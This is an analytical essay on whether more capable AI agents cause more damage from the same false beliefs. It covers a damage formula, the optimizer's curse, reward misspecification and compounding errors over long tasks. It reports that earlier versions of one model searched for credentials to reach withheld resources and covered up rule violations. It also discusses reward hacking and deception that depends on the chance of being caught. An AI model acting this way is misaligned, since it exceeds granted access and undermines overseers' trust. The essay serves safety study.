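# Whether more capable agents turn the same world-model errors into larger damage

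## The claim and the quantities it involves

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out actions as well as producing text. It runs commands, edits files, places orders or sends messages to complete a task. It chooses these actions based on assumptions about its surroundings, some of which are false. Some AI safety researchers argue that the same false assumptions do more damage as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent has more ways to act on them. The opposing view is that more capable agents make so many fewer mistakes that the damage falls.

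Two agents both believe that a certain database is a disposable copy, but it is the live one that a company's customers use. The first agent can only write reports. It reports that the database is safe to delete, which does no harm unless an engineer reads the report, trusts it and deletes the database without checking. The second agent has permission to delete databases and deletes this one. Both agents made the same error, but the second agent's can cause far more damage, and nobody has a chance to catch it first.

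Such beliefs belong to an agent's world model, which is whatever it uses to represent the state of its surroundings and predict what its actions will do. Definitions of the term vary. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, also require the model to predict what follows from a given action, so that a planner could compare deleting with not deleting before doing either. The broader definition suits language-model agents better, since they don't need a separate component that simulates the future. Text is full of events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu notes that a network may learn an implicit model of the world by learning to predict the next word.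 Saying that an agent believes a database is a disposable copy means that it plans and acts as though this were true, even if the belief isn't written down anywhere inside it.

A world-model error is a false belief about the present state of the surroundings (which database this is) or about the effects of an action (that deleting it will leave customers' data untouched). Most such errors are harmless, so the ones worth counting are those that affect a choice. An agent can be wrong about the database's size, age and author and still choose correctly, or be right about nearly everything except the one fact the choice depends on. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. They conclude that predictive accuracy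 alone cannot establish safety.

People often use "capability" to cover skill, permissions and reach, which the database example separates. Strictly, capability means skill, or what the agent could do if it were free to try. A permission is something that an operator or a computer system lets the agent do, such as write to a table or spend up to $500. Reach is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, given its skills, tools and permissions and the systems connected to them. The two agents above may run on the same language model, and an operator may have given the second agent one extra permission.

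A more skilled agent can also gain access it wasn't given. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited set of customers in April 2026, that earlier versions had searched the computer's running processes for login credentials. In several cases they got into resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. An agent like that may be able to delete data even if its settings don't allow it.

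### False beliefs and wrong goals

An agent that knowingly deletes a live database has a different fault from one that mistakes it for another database, and most writing on AI risk concerns the first kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes two definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned "if they are undesirable from a human perspective", while Joe Carlsmith applies the word to unintended behavior that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Neither definition covers an agent that wipes the wrong database while trying to follow its instructions.

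*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. In its example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.

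One way to check whether a false belief caused an agent's behavior is to correct the belief and see whether the behavior changes. If an agent stops once it learns that a database is live, the false belief was the cause, but if it carries on, something else is wrong. People seldom have a chance to run this test outside a laboratory, and some cases resist it even in principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The report classes this as a wrong goal that the agent learned by generalizing incorrectly from its training. But an agent that wanted the coin and wrongly believed it was still in the old spot could also have taken the same path.

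*Epistemic Traps* (2026) formalizes this difficulty. An agent decides whether to deceive by comparing its estimate of the chance of getting caught with a critical threshold, above which deception is not worthwhile. If the highest estimate its world model can represent is below the threshold, no amount of evidence will deter it, even if the true chance of getting caught is high. An onlooker who sees the persistent deception infers a bad goal, although the agent's restricted set of possible beliefs is enough to produce it. Still, an agent that would deceive whenever it expected to get away with it does not have entirely good goals. Shah and colleagues settle some of these cases by definition. They define "knowing" very broadly, and they count a model as misaligned if training taught it to honestly believe that some harmful action is good.

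The distinction matters in practice because developers often analyze the two faults separately and give mistakes less attention. The threat model in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, "does not cover" honest mistakes or intentional misuse. Anthropic's next such report, in August, still excluded honest mistakes, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz thought this was too narrow because the recent problems at OpenAI had mostly been incidental harm rather than harm a model intended.

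Shah and colleagues also put mistakes out of scope. They argue that because a mistake involves no adversary, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They say it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, partly because they define "severe harm" as significant harm to humanity as a whole, which is a very high bar. The argument is good for agents that act at roughly human speed with roughly human reach, but weaker for the agents in dispute, which exceed both.

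### The damage formula

Four quantities are enough to state the dispute precisely:

- *n*, the number of decisions the agent makes in a period;
- *e*, the error rate: the share of those decisions that rest on a false belief that matters to the choice;
- *a*, the uncaught share: the share of those mistaken decisions that go ahead because no check, question or refusal stops them;
- *s*, the loss per error: the average damage from an uncaught error, after the operator has recovered whatever it can.

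Expected damage per period = *n* × *e* × *a* × *s*

Others split risk similarly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 formulation, in which risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity when one occurs. Its severity scale stops at 1.0, for "high", so it is poorly suited to detecting growth in *s*. Losing one customer's booking and losing the whole booking system could both score 1.0. Anthropic's August risk report multiplies the probability of occurrence, the expected harm and the fraction of harm that nobody mitigates. Mowshowitz called that an accounting identity, true but not obviously useful. The same holds for the product here, which is correct by definition for any agent and so favors neither side of the argument over how the four numbers change as agents improve.

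The claim is that *n* and *s* rise with capability, so a fixed *e* causes more damage. Anthropic made a version of this claim in the Mythos Preview system card to explain how its best-aligned model so far could also pose its greatest alignment-related risk. Similarly, a seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places. The card names three routes from capability to risk, and each affects at least one term in the formula. More capable models can cause greater harm when they act on bad intentions or on "dangerous misunderstandings of user requests" (*s*). They often choose methods that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, which weakens casual oversight (*a*). People can also usefully give them more autonomy and more powerful tools, and then watch them less closely (*n*, *s*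 and *a* together). The first route combines false beliefs with wrong goals, so the card's evidence, including its finding that failures were rarer but more serious, does not isolate the effect of false beliefs. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) cites the same passage when it suggests that such harms may follow an "inverse scaling law", growing with capability.

The counterclaim is that *e* and *a* fall at least as fast as *n* and *s* rise. More capable agents have more knowledge and check more. They are also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right, so they can stop and ask at the right moments.

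To illustrate "at least as fast" with invented figures, suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day. Two percent of them rest on a false belief that matters, half of those go ahead uncaught, and each uncaught error causes $100 of damage on average. That is ten uncaught errors and $1,000 of damage a day. If *n* and *s* each rise tenfold, to 10,000 decisions a day and $1,000 per uncaught error, and nothing else changes, the damage rises to $100,000 a day. To bring it back to $1,000, *e* × *a* has to fall a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. The agent could achieve this alone by cutting its error rate from 2% to 0.02%, or the agent and its overseers could share the reduction, with *e* falling to 0.2% and *a* to 5%.

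If *n* grows by a factor of *j* and *s* by a factor of *k*, *e* × *a* must shrink by a factor of *j* × *k* for damage to stay level. For example, if *n* and *s* both double every year while *e* halves, damage still doubles every year unless overseers also halve the share of errors they miss.

The four terms depend on one another, which makes forecasting harder than the arithmetic suggests. People who see few errors may stop looking for them, so a fall in *e* can raise *a*. Checks that catch the more damaging errors but let minor ones through lower both *s* and *a*. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the importance of *a* with an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. With the same error rate, it may be a useful assistant when a person approves its output before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

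### Damage per what?

Suppose that *e* × *a* falls tenfold in the example instead of a hundredfold. The later agent then makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 0.1% of them end in an uncaught error, each costing $1,000. Judging whether it has become more dangerous requires a few more invented figures. Suppose each agent completes 100 tasks a day. The earlier agent's tasks take ten decisions and are worth $50 each, and the worst error it could make costs $5,000. The later agent's tasks take a hundred decisions and are worth $1,000 each, and the worst error it could make costs $10 million.

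| Measure | Earlier agent | Later agent | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage per decision | $1 | $1 | none |
| Damage per task | $10 | $100 | 10 times higher |
| Damage per year | $365,000 | $3.65 million | 10 times higher |
| Damage per dollar of useful work | 20 cents | 10 cents | halved |
| Worst single error | $5,000 | $10 million | 2,000 times higher |

Every row describes the same pair of agents. A company that collects the value of the work has reason to be pleased with the fourth row. Its customers, whose records are in the database, may get little of that value and care more about the last row. "Larger damage" most plainly means the total over a period, which the formula gives. But someone who says that damage doesn't grow, meaning damage per unit of work, may not disagree with someone who says that the total does.

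Published figures are usually hard to compare. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of the model covered up rule violations in under 0.001% of interactions, and that its monitoring found clear cases in under one in a million transcripts of its coding tool. It also reported attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, and "a few dozen" significant incidents in all. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds. If a session held 200 completions and the attempts occurred at random, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of sessions. These figures also count unwanted actions, whatever their cause, and don't measure the damage.

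Older industries decide in advance what unit to count errors against. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This target is a rate, so doubling the flight hours at that rate doubles the number of catastrophic errors.

The worst case needs separate treatment because *s* is an average, and very different patterns of loss can have the same average. The later agent makes ten uncaught errors a day at a mean cost of $1,000. Every error might cost $1,000, or 9,999 in 10,000 might cost nothing and the remaining one $10 million. Expected damage is $10,000 a day either way, but in the second case the expensive error occurs about once every 2.7 years, and there is a 69% chance that the agent's first full year shows no damage. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for a related reason. An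 agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a respectable average, so they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

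## More available actions

Giving an agent more actions can increase the damage it does in two ways, even if it judges each action as reliably as before. Some of the new actions, such as deleting databases, may have worse outcomes than the old ones, which raises *s* in the damage formula. The agent also has more options to compare, so it has more chances to find one that it wrongly rates highly, which raises *e*.

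The number of new actions has very little effect on how bad the worst case is, but it has much more effect on how often the agent picks the wrong option. A thousand new fonts for an agent's reports would not change the worst outcome, while a single dangerous permission could make it far worse.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the top one. It occurs even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning the errors in each option's estimate average out to zero. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so the top option's estimate is too high on average.

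Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *V* for an option's estimated value and *μ* for its true value, and let *c* be the option the agent chooses and *b* the one that is truly best. Then

*V*(*c*) − *μ*(*c*) ≥ *V*(*c*) − *μ*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*b*) − *μ*(*b*)

The left inequality holds because *b* is truly at least as good as *c*, and the right one holds because *c* has the highest estimate. The last expression is the estimation error for one fixed option. That error averages zero, so the overestimate of the chosen option averages zero or more.

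The average error in the highest estimate grows with the number of options, *N*. Suppose the options are all equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If *F*(*v*) is the chance that one estimate falls below *v*, the chance that all *N* do is *F*(*v*) raised to the power *N*, which gives the distribution of the highest estimate. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56σ for 2 options, 1.54σ for 10, 2.51σ for 100 and 3.24σ for 1,000. This error grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *N*.

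Overestimating an option's value does not by itself cause damage. If all the options are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing any of them, even if the result disappoints its operator. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, places the "curse" in the over-optimistic estimate rather than in the decision. The decision goes wrong when the agent compares its favorite option with one whose value it knows better, such as doing nothing.

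For example, suppose an agent can either leave a system alone, at no cost, or make one of *N* changes to it, each of which would do $200 of damage. The agent's estimates of the changes' values are right on average, with independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $100. It makes the top-rated change if that change looks profitable.

| Changes compared | Average overestimate of the top-rated change | Chance that the agent makes a harmful change |
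| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0 | 2.3% |
| 2 | $56 | 4.5% |
| 10 | $154 | 21% |
| 100 | $251 | 90% |
| 1,000 | $324 | almost 100% |

The agent judges each change as accurately in the last row as in the first. Its error rate per decision still rises from 2.3% to almost 100%, because a decision goes wrong if even one of the agent's estimates makes a bad change look good.

This example is deliberately harsh, since every change does harm and the agent doesn't know it. When options differ in value, a longer list also contains better ones. Suppose instead that the true values of the changes vary around zero, also with a standard deviation of $100. Then, on average, half of the highest estimate is real value and half is error. An agent choosing among ten changes gains $109 on average, and one choosing among 1,000 gains $229. The second agent expects about $458, so its error is larger, but its operator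 is still better off.

Large differences between options also make the best one easier to spot. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were one standard deviation of the estimation error (σ) apart. The decision maker picked the best option 73% of the time and overestimated the chosen option by 0.54σ on average, compared with 0.85σ when all three were equal. When the true values were 3σ apart, the overestimate fell to 0.07σ. The 0.54σ and 0.07σ figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22σ instead of 0.54σ because of an error in the simulation.

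Errors shared across options have different effects from independent ones. If an agent overrates every option by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and the optimizer's curse disappears. But a false belief about its surroundings often makes an agent overrate a whole class of actions without overrating the safe alternative. An agent that mistakes a live database for a disposable copy will overrate deleting it, overwriting it and running an untested script on it, but will not overrate leaving it alone. In that case, one false belief is enough to make a destructive action look best, and the number of destructive options hardly matters.

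*N* also counts only the options an agent compares. A computer accepts more commands than anyone could list, but an agent built on a language model usually proposes one or a few and doesn't score the rest. The table applies more directly to systems that generate many candidate plans and keep the highest-scoring one.

### How much the choice can lose

If an agent estimates every action's value to within ε and picks the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most 2ε compared with the best action, however many actions are available. The chosen action is worth at least its estimate minus ε. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's estimate, which is at least the best action's true value minus ε.

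The loss gets close to 2ε only when the agent badly underrates the best action and badly overrates the one it picks. Adding actions makes this combination more likely but can't push the loss past 2ε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a related formula for *m* equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by ε(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average. This is 0.33ε for two actions, 0.82ε for ten and 0.98ε for a hundred, and it never reaches ε.

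If the errors in the example with the harmful changes were uniformly distributed with the same standard deviation of $100, none would exceed $173 in either direction. A change that does $200 of damage would then always look like a loss of at least $27, so the agent would leave the system alone even with a million changes to consider. The normal distribution has no such limit, so the chance of a harmful choice in the table keeps rising with the number of changes.

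So extra actions do more harm than the limit allows only if they bring larger errors, as powerful actions usually do. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a database is live at 1% when the evidence supports 5%. If deleting a live database costs $1,000, the agent underestimates the expected cost of deletion by $40. If it costs $10 million, the same mistake leads to an underestimate of $400,000. ε can therefore grow in proportion to the stakes of an agent's actions while its factual accuracy stays constant. This is the best theoretical argument that the same world-model errors do more damage, and it depends on the stakes of the new actions rather than their number.

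Some errors are also heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Mistaking one thing for another often produces such errors. An agent may estimate the effect of deleting old files hundreds of times and be off by only a few dollars each time, then be off by millions for the one folder that held the only copy of the accounts.

Heavy-tailed errors make a long list of options much more dangerous. If each change in the example did $600 of damage instead of $200, an agent comparing 1,000 changes with normal errors would make a harmful one in about one decision in a million. If the errors had the same standard deviation but followed Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the agent would make a harmful change in 61% of decisions. More options can also stop helping. If the errors have heavier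 tails than the real differences between options, the top-ranked option on a long enough list is there almost entirely because of error, and on average it is no better than one picked at random.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every estimate with "disciplined skepticism". Before ranking the options, the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior, which is what experience suggests such options are usually worth. If both are normal, with prior mean *m* and prior standard deviation τ, the revised value is

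*m* + (*V* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This shrinks every estimate toward *m*, more strongly when the estimates are noisy. If the agent in the table knew that changes of this kind usually cost about $200, give or take $100, it would move each estimate halfway to −$200. A harmful change would then need an error of more than $400 to look profitable. With 100 changes to compare, the chance of choosing a harmful one falls from 90% to 0.3%.

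Shrinking estimates toward the prior helps when an agent compares a noisy option with a well-understood one, but it doesn't change the ranking of options that have the same prior and the same amount of noise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the first case with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box was exact and read 50. The labels on the other nine were off by random amounts of up to 19 coins, and the highest read 60. All nine held 45 coins, so someone who trusted the highest label would have ended up with five fewer coins than the exactly labeled box held.

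Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where the prior should come from. A company that has changed thousands of settings can look up how those changes turned out. For an action that nobody has taken before, the agent has to get the prior from the same world model that may be wrong. Heavy-tailed errors are another problem, because a rule that halves every error still leaves the largest ones very large. With such errors, the most extreme estimates need the most shrinking, and an agent that assumes normally distributed errors won't shrink them enough.

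### Overrated actions in learning agents and planners

Researchers have dealt with this problem for decades in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, the agent estimates how much future reward each action will lead to. After each step, it updates the estimate using the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. Taking the highest estimate favors actions that the agent overrates, and the update passes the overestimate back to earlier actions.

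Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the effect in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on Atari video games. DQN's value estimates were too high in all six games they plotted. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped as it began. Their fix, Double DQN, uses one network to pick the best action and another to estimate its value, so an overestimate in one is less likely to recur in the other. Double DQN scored much higher on several games, which is good evidence that the overestimates had been causing worse decisions as well as results that fell short of the estimates.

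Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, directly tested the effect of the number of actions. In their simplest experiment, every action had an average reward of zero, with random noise. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning rated its best action too highly, and by more with 80 actions than with 20. Double Q-learning, which uses separate estimates, rated it too low, and that error also grew with the number of actions. Part of the increase probably came from having fewer tries per action, since 10,000 updates allow 500 each with 20 actions but only 125 each with 80. An agent with many new actions may well have the same shortage of experience with each one.

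The overestimate can still grow slowly as the number of actions rises. *QSIM* (2026) considers teams of agents, where each added member multiplies the number of joint actions. It derives an upper limit on the overestimate that grows with the square root of the team's size. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but the limit is only about 3.2 times the limit for a single agent. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found, as Smith and Winkler had, that overestimation matters less when the true values of the actions are far apart.

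Agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings can exploit the model's flaws. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network to imitate part of the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation, scoring it on how many time steps it survived. In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that made half-formed fireballs vanish, which isn't possible in the real game.

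In one later version, the controller survived for 2,086 steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 achieved with random moves. This is weaker evidence that the controller exploited flaws than it looks, because the monsters in that version never fired, whatever the player did, so nearly any controller would have scored well. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, so that exploiting its flaws worked less reliably, the controller survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

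Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *AI Finds A Way* as one of 26 anecdotes, and suggest that the usual constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable. They chose the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such exploits happen or whether they are becoming more common.

Experiments from 2026 on robot planning come closer to testing this, because they hold the world model fixed and vary how many plans the planners consider. The planners sample hundreds of action sequences, use the model to predict where each will lead, and score each prediction by how closely it resembles an image of the goal. They then sample more sequences similar to the best ones.

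Considering more candidate plans often helps. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a planner with a small search succeeded in 12.5% of episodes on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. With a larger search and the same scoring, it succeeded in 67.4%. The planner had been failing because it never found a good plan. On PointMaze, a navigation task, the final candidates included a working plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scoring plan worked in only 56.2%, so the planner often scored a failing plan above a working one.

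*Search or Scoring?* (2026) explains when each kind of failure occurs. World models predict less accurately away from their training data. When prediction errors are small, a larger search finds better plans. When the errors are large, the planner selects the actions that the model overrates most, and a larger search makes this worse. Errors were this large in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and in two models trained on real-robot data and tested in a simulated kitchen. So the harm from comparing more options depends on how accurate the model is, and should be greatest in unfamiliar surroundings.

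The damage from model errors also depends on the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) attributes to the model only the failures that remain with the best possible planner. If a planner reaches situations that the model never saw in training and returns a plan that the model overrates, the paper attributes the failure to the planner, because another planner could have avoided it with the same model. One way to avoid such failures is to have a separately trained system propose sensible candidate plans. When *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested this, success peaked at 16 candidates.

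### More capable agents with a fixed error

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) held an error fixed while the agents became more capable. They trained agents on rewards that differed from what the designers wanted, in four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, blood-sugar control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards across these environments and tracked both the flawed reward and the true one.

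For all nine flawed rewards, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks lowered the true reward in five cases, suddenly in four of them. In one traffic simulation, the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars, but the designers wanted short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, so highway traffic stayed fast but the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

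Other kinds of capability were each tested in only one environment. The closest of these to having more actions was action resolution, tested in the traffic simulation, where the agent chose its acceleration from a coarse or fine set of values. Finer control left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more accurate infection data lowered the true reward slightly. In *Riverraid*, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Larger networks trained on the same flawed reward had not caused such a drop.

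The designers gave these agents flawed rewards, so the error was in what the agents valued. Part of the result still applies to false beliefs, because an agent ranks actions by combining what it expects to happen with how much it values that outcome, and an error in either can make it rank a bad action first. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, even where the agents did badly. Similarly, an agent whose world model is right about most situations can still choose badly if it searches hard for the one that looks best.

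The result about better data should not carry over to false beliefs, because an agent with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and sharper observation gives it more chances to notice. An agent with a flawed reward gets no such sign when it collects that reward, so sharper observation only helps it pursue the wrong thing. The experiments also kept each reward flaw the same size as the agents improved, which matches the assumption of a fixed error but provides no evidence on whether false beliefs stay fixed as agents become more capable.

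The sudden drops matter for oversight because the good behavior of smaller agents would not have predicted them. Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. If oversight of more capable agents works no better than this, *a* will stay high when *s* jumps.

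### Actions that catch mistakes

New actions can also reduce damage. An agent with more permissions may be able to read a server's logs, ask an engineer, try a script on a copy or restore a backup. Each of these adds an option but lowers *e*, *a* or *s*.

A simple check can prevent most of the harm from the optimizer's curse. The agent in the earlier example compares 100 changes, each of which would do $200 of damage, and makes a harmful change 90% of the time. If it estimates the top-rated change a second time, with an independent error of the same size, and goes ahead only if the change looks profitable both times, the chance of a harmful change falls to about 2%. If it also moves down the list whenever a change fails the check, the chance is still only 5%.

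The second estimate has to be independent, which is also why Double Q-learning uses two sets of estimates. If someone has mislabeled a live database as a test copy, the agent would have to check something other than the label, such as whether customers' orders are still arriving in the database, because rereading the label would only repeat the error.

Some recent agents build checks of this kind into their planning. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) plays puzzle games whose rules it has to discover. It writes a program that predicts what each action will do, plans with that program, and compares every prediction with what happens. If a prediction fails, it abandons the plan and gathers more examples to repair the program. When it has no plan that leads to a reward, it can run experiments on objects whose effects are uncertain. The game-playing agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) simulates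 the next three steps ten times and makes a new plan if the results differ too much from its original prediction. This catches plans that looked good only because of a lucky simulation, but not mistakes in the model itself, since every simulation uses the same model.

Experiments are also safer in a game than elsewhere. A player can lose a level and start again, but an agent can't safely test whether a database is live by deleting it. The most helpful checks in such cases change nothing, like reading a log or asking a question, but an agent has to see a reason to use them. An agent already certain that the database is a disposable copy will expect to learn nothing by asking.

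## Longer chains of action

An agent that works through a hundred steps has a hundred chances to act on a false belief, and a mistake at one step can spoil the steps after it. If an agent confuses two customer tables at the last step of a long job, it has to redo only that step, but if it confuses them at the second step, it may have to redo nearly everything. A longer chain of actions therefore raises *n* in the damage formula and often raises *s* as well. If both grow in proportion to the number of steps, damage grows with the square of that number.

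### A small model error over many steps

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how wrong an agent can be about the value of a plan when its world model is slightly wrong. In the setting of the lemma, the agent takes an action at each step, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. The lemma uses five quantities:

- *γ*, the discount factor: a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), is roughly how many steps ahead matter. With a maximum reward of 1, it is also the largest value a plan can have.
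- *V*, the plan's true value: the discounted rewards it would collect on average.
- *V̂*, the value that the agent's model predicts for the same plan.
- *ε*, the transition error: the most probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action.
- *δ*, the reward error: the model's largest mistake about the reward for one step.

The lemma is then

|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *δ*/(1 − *γ*) + *γε*/(1 − *γ*)²

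*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) has an extra 2 in the denominator of the last term because it adds the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities to measure transition error, which counts each misplaced bit of probability twice. The two versions are equivalent.

The proof compares the two values one step at a time. Ignoring reward errors, let Δ be the largest gap between *V* and *V̂* in any state. The model assigns at most *ε* of the probability to wrong next states. The value of a state can't be wrong by more than 1/(1 − *γ*), so these mistakes add at most *γε*/(1 − *γ*) to the gap after discounting. Where the model predicts the next state correctly, that state's value may still be off by up to Δ, which discounting reduces to *γ*Δ. So Δ ≤ *γε*/(1 − *γ*) + *γ*Δ, and solving for Δ gives the last term of the lemma. One factor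 of 1/(1 − *γ*) comes from the largest value error a single wrong transition can cause, and the other from the number of steps at which one could occur.

Here is the result for a transition error of 0.001 and no reward error:

| *γ* | Effective horizon | Limit on the value error | As a share of the largest possible value | Lobel and Parr's tighter limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.09 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
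| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.9 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 999 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 99,990 | 999.9% | 91% |

The last row of the original limit is useless because no prediction can be wrong by ten times the largest possible value. The original proof adds another 0.001 of misplaced probability at every step, even after the model has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the predicted future still overlaps with the real one. They also describe a case where the error exactly equals their limit. In one version, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, but each step has a small chance of putting it in a state where it never earns anything again. The agent's model leaves out this possibility.

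An agent that follows the best plan according to its model loses at most twice the value error, for the same reason that a single choice loses at most twice the largest estimation error.

These are upper limits on the damage, not forecasts. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that *ε* is the model's worst error over all states and actions, which is hard to measure in practice. A model that is very wrong about one state has a large *ε*, but the agent loses nothing from that error if it never reaches the state. A model that is wrong by 0.001 on average may be far more wrong in a few states, in which case the limits in the table don't apply.

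The table also assumes that a plan can do no worse than earn nothing, but deleting a live database can do far more harm than the task was worth. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma for any maximum reward, with the same constants. The transition term grows in proportion to that maximum, so the effects of higher stakes and longer horizons multiply.

### Agents that copy an expert

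When an agent learns by copying an expert, its total error can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. The agent trains only on situations the expert encountered, so one mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on this effect in 2010. If the agent chooses wrongly in a fraction *ε* of the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over *T* steps the agent's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²*ε*. With *ε* = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 over 10 steps, 10 over 100 steps and 1,000 over 1,000 steps, the last of which would mean that every step went wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the loss does grow this fast in some problems.

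Their remedy, DAgger, corrects the agent during training. The agent acts, the expert shows what it would have done in each situation the agent reached, and the agent retrains on all the examples so far. The extra cost is at most about *uTε*, where *ε* is the error rate in the agent's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always keep that added cost to 5, the limit over 1,000 steps falls from 1,000 to about 5. But if even the expert can't recover, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of the number of steps.

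Quadratic growth can be avoided even without this kind of correction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes agents trained to copy an expert using the logarithmic loss, a standard objective. It assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the agent can represent the expert's behavior and uses one rule for every step. Under these assumptions, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In effect, the chance that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in a task depends on how many demonstrations it saw, not on how long they were. Its error rate per step therefore falls as tasks get longer, so it is wrong to assume a fixed error rate in this setting. Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy, and for them quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

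### Whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on

In the simplest model of a long task, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It therefore completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to calculate that the longest task an agent completes with probability *q* is about ln(*q*)/ln(*p*) steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has even odds of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has even odds of completing 693. If operators give the better agent tasks ten times as long, the number of errors per task stays the same, but each error can affect ten times as many steps.

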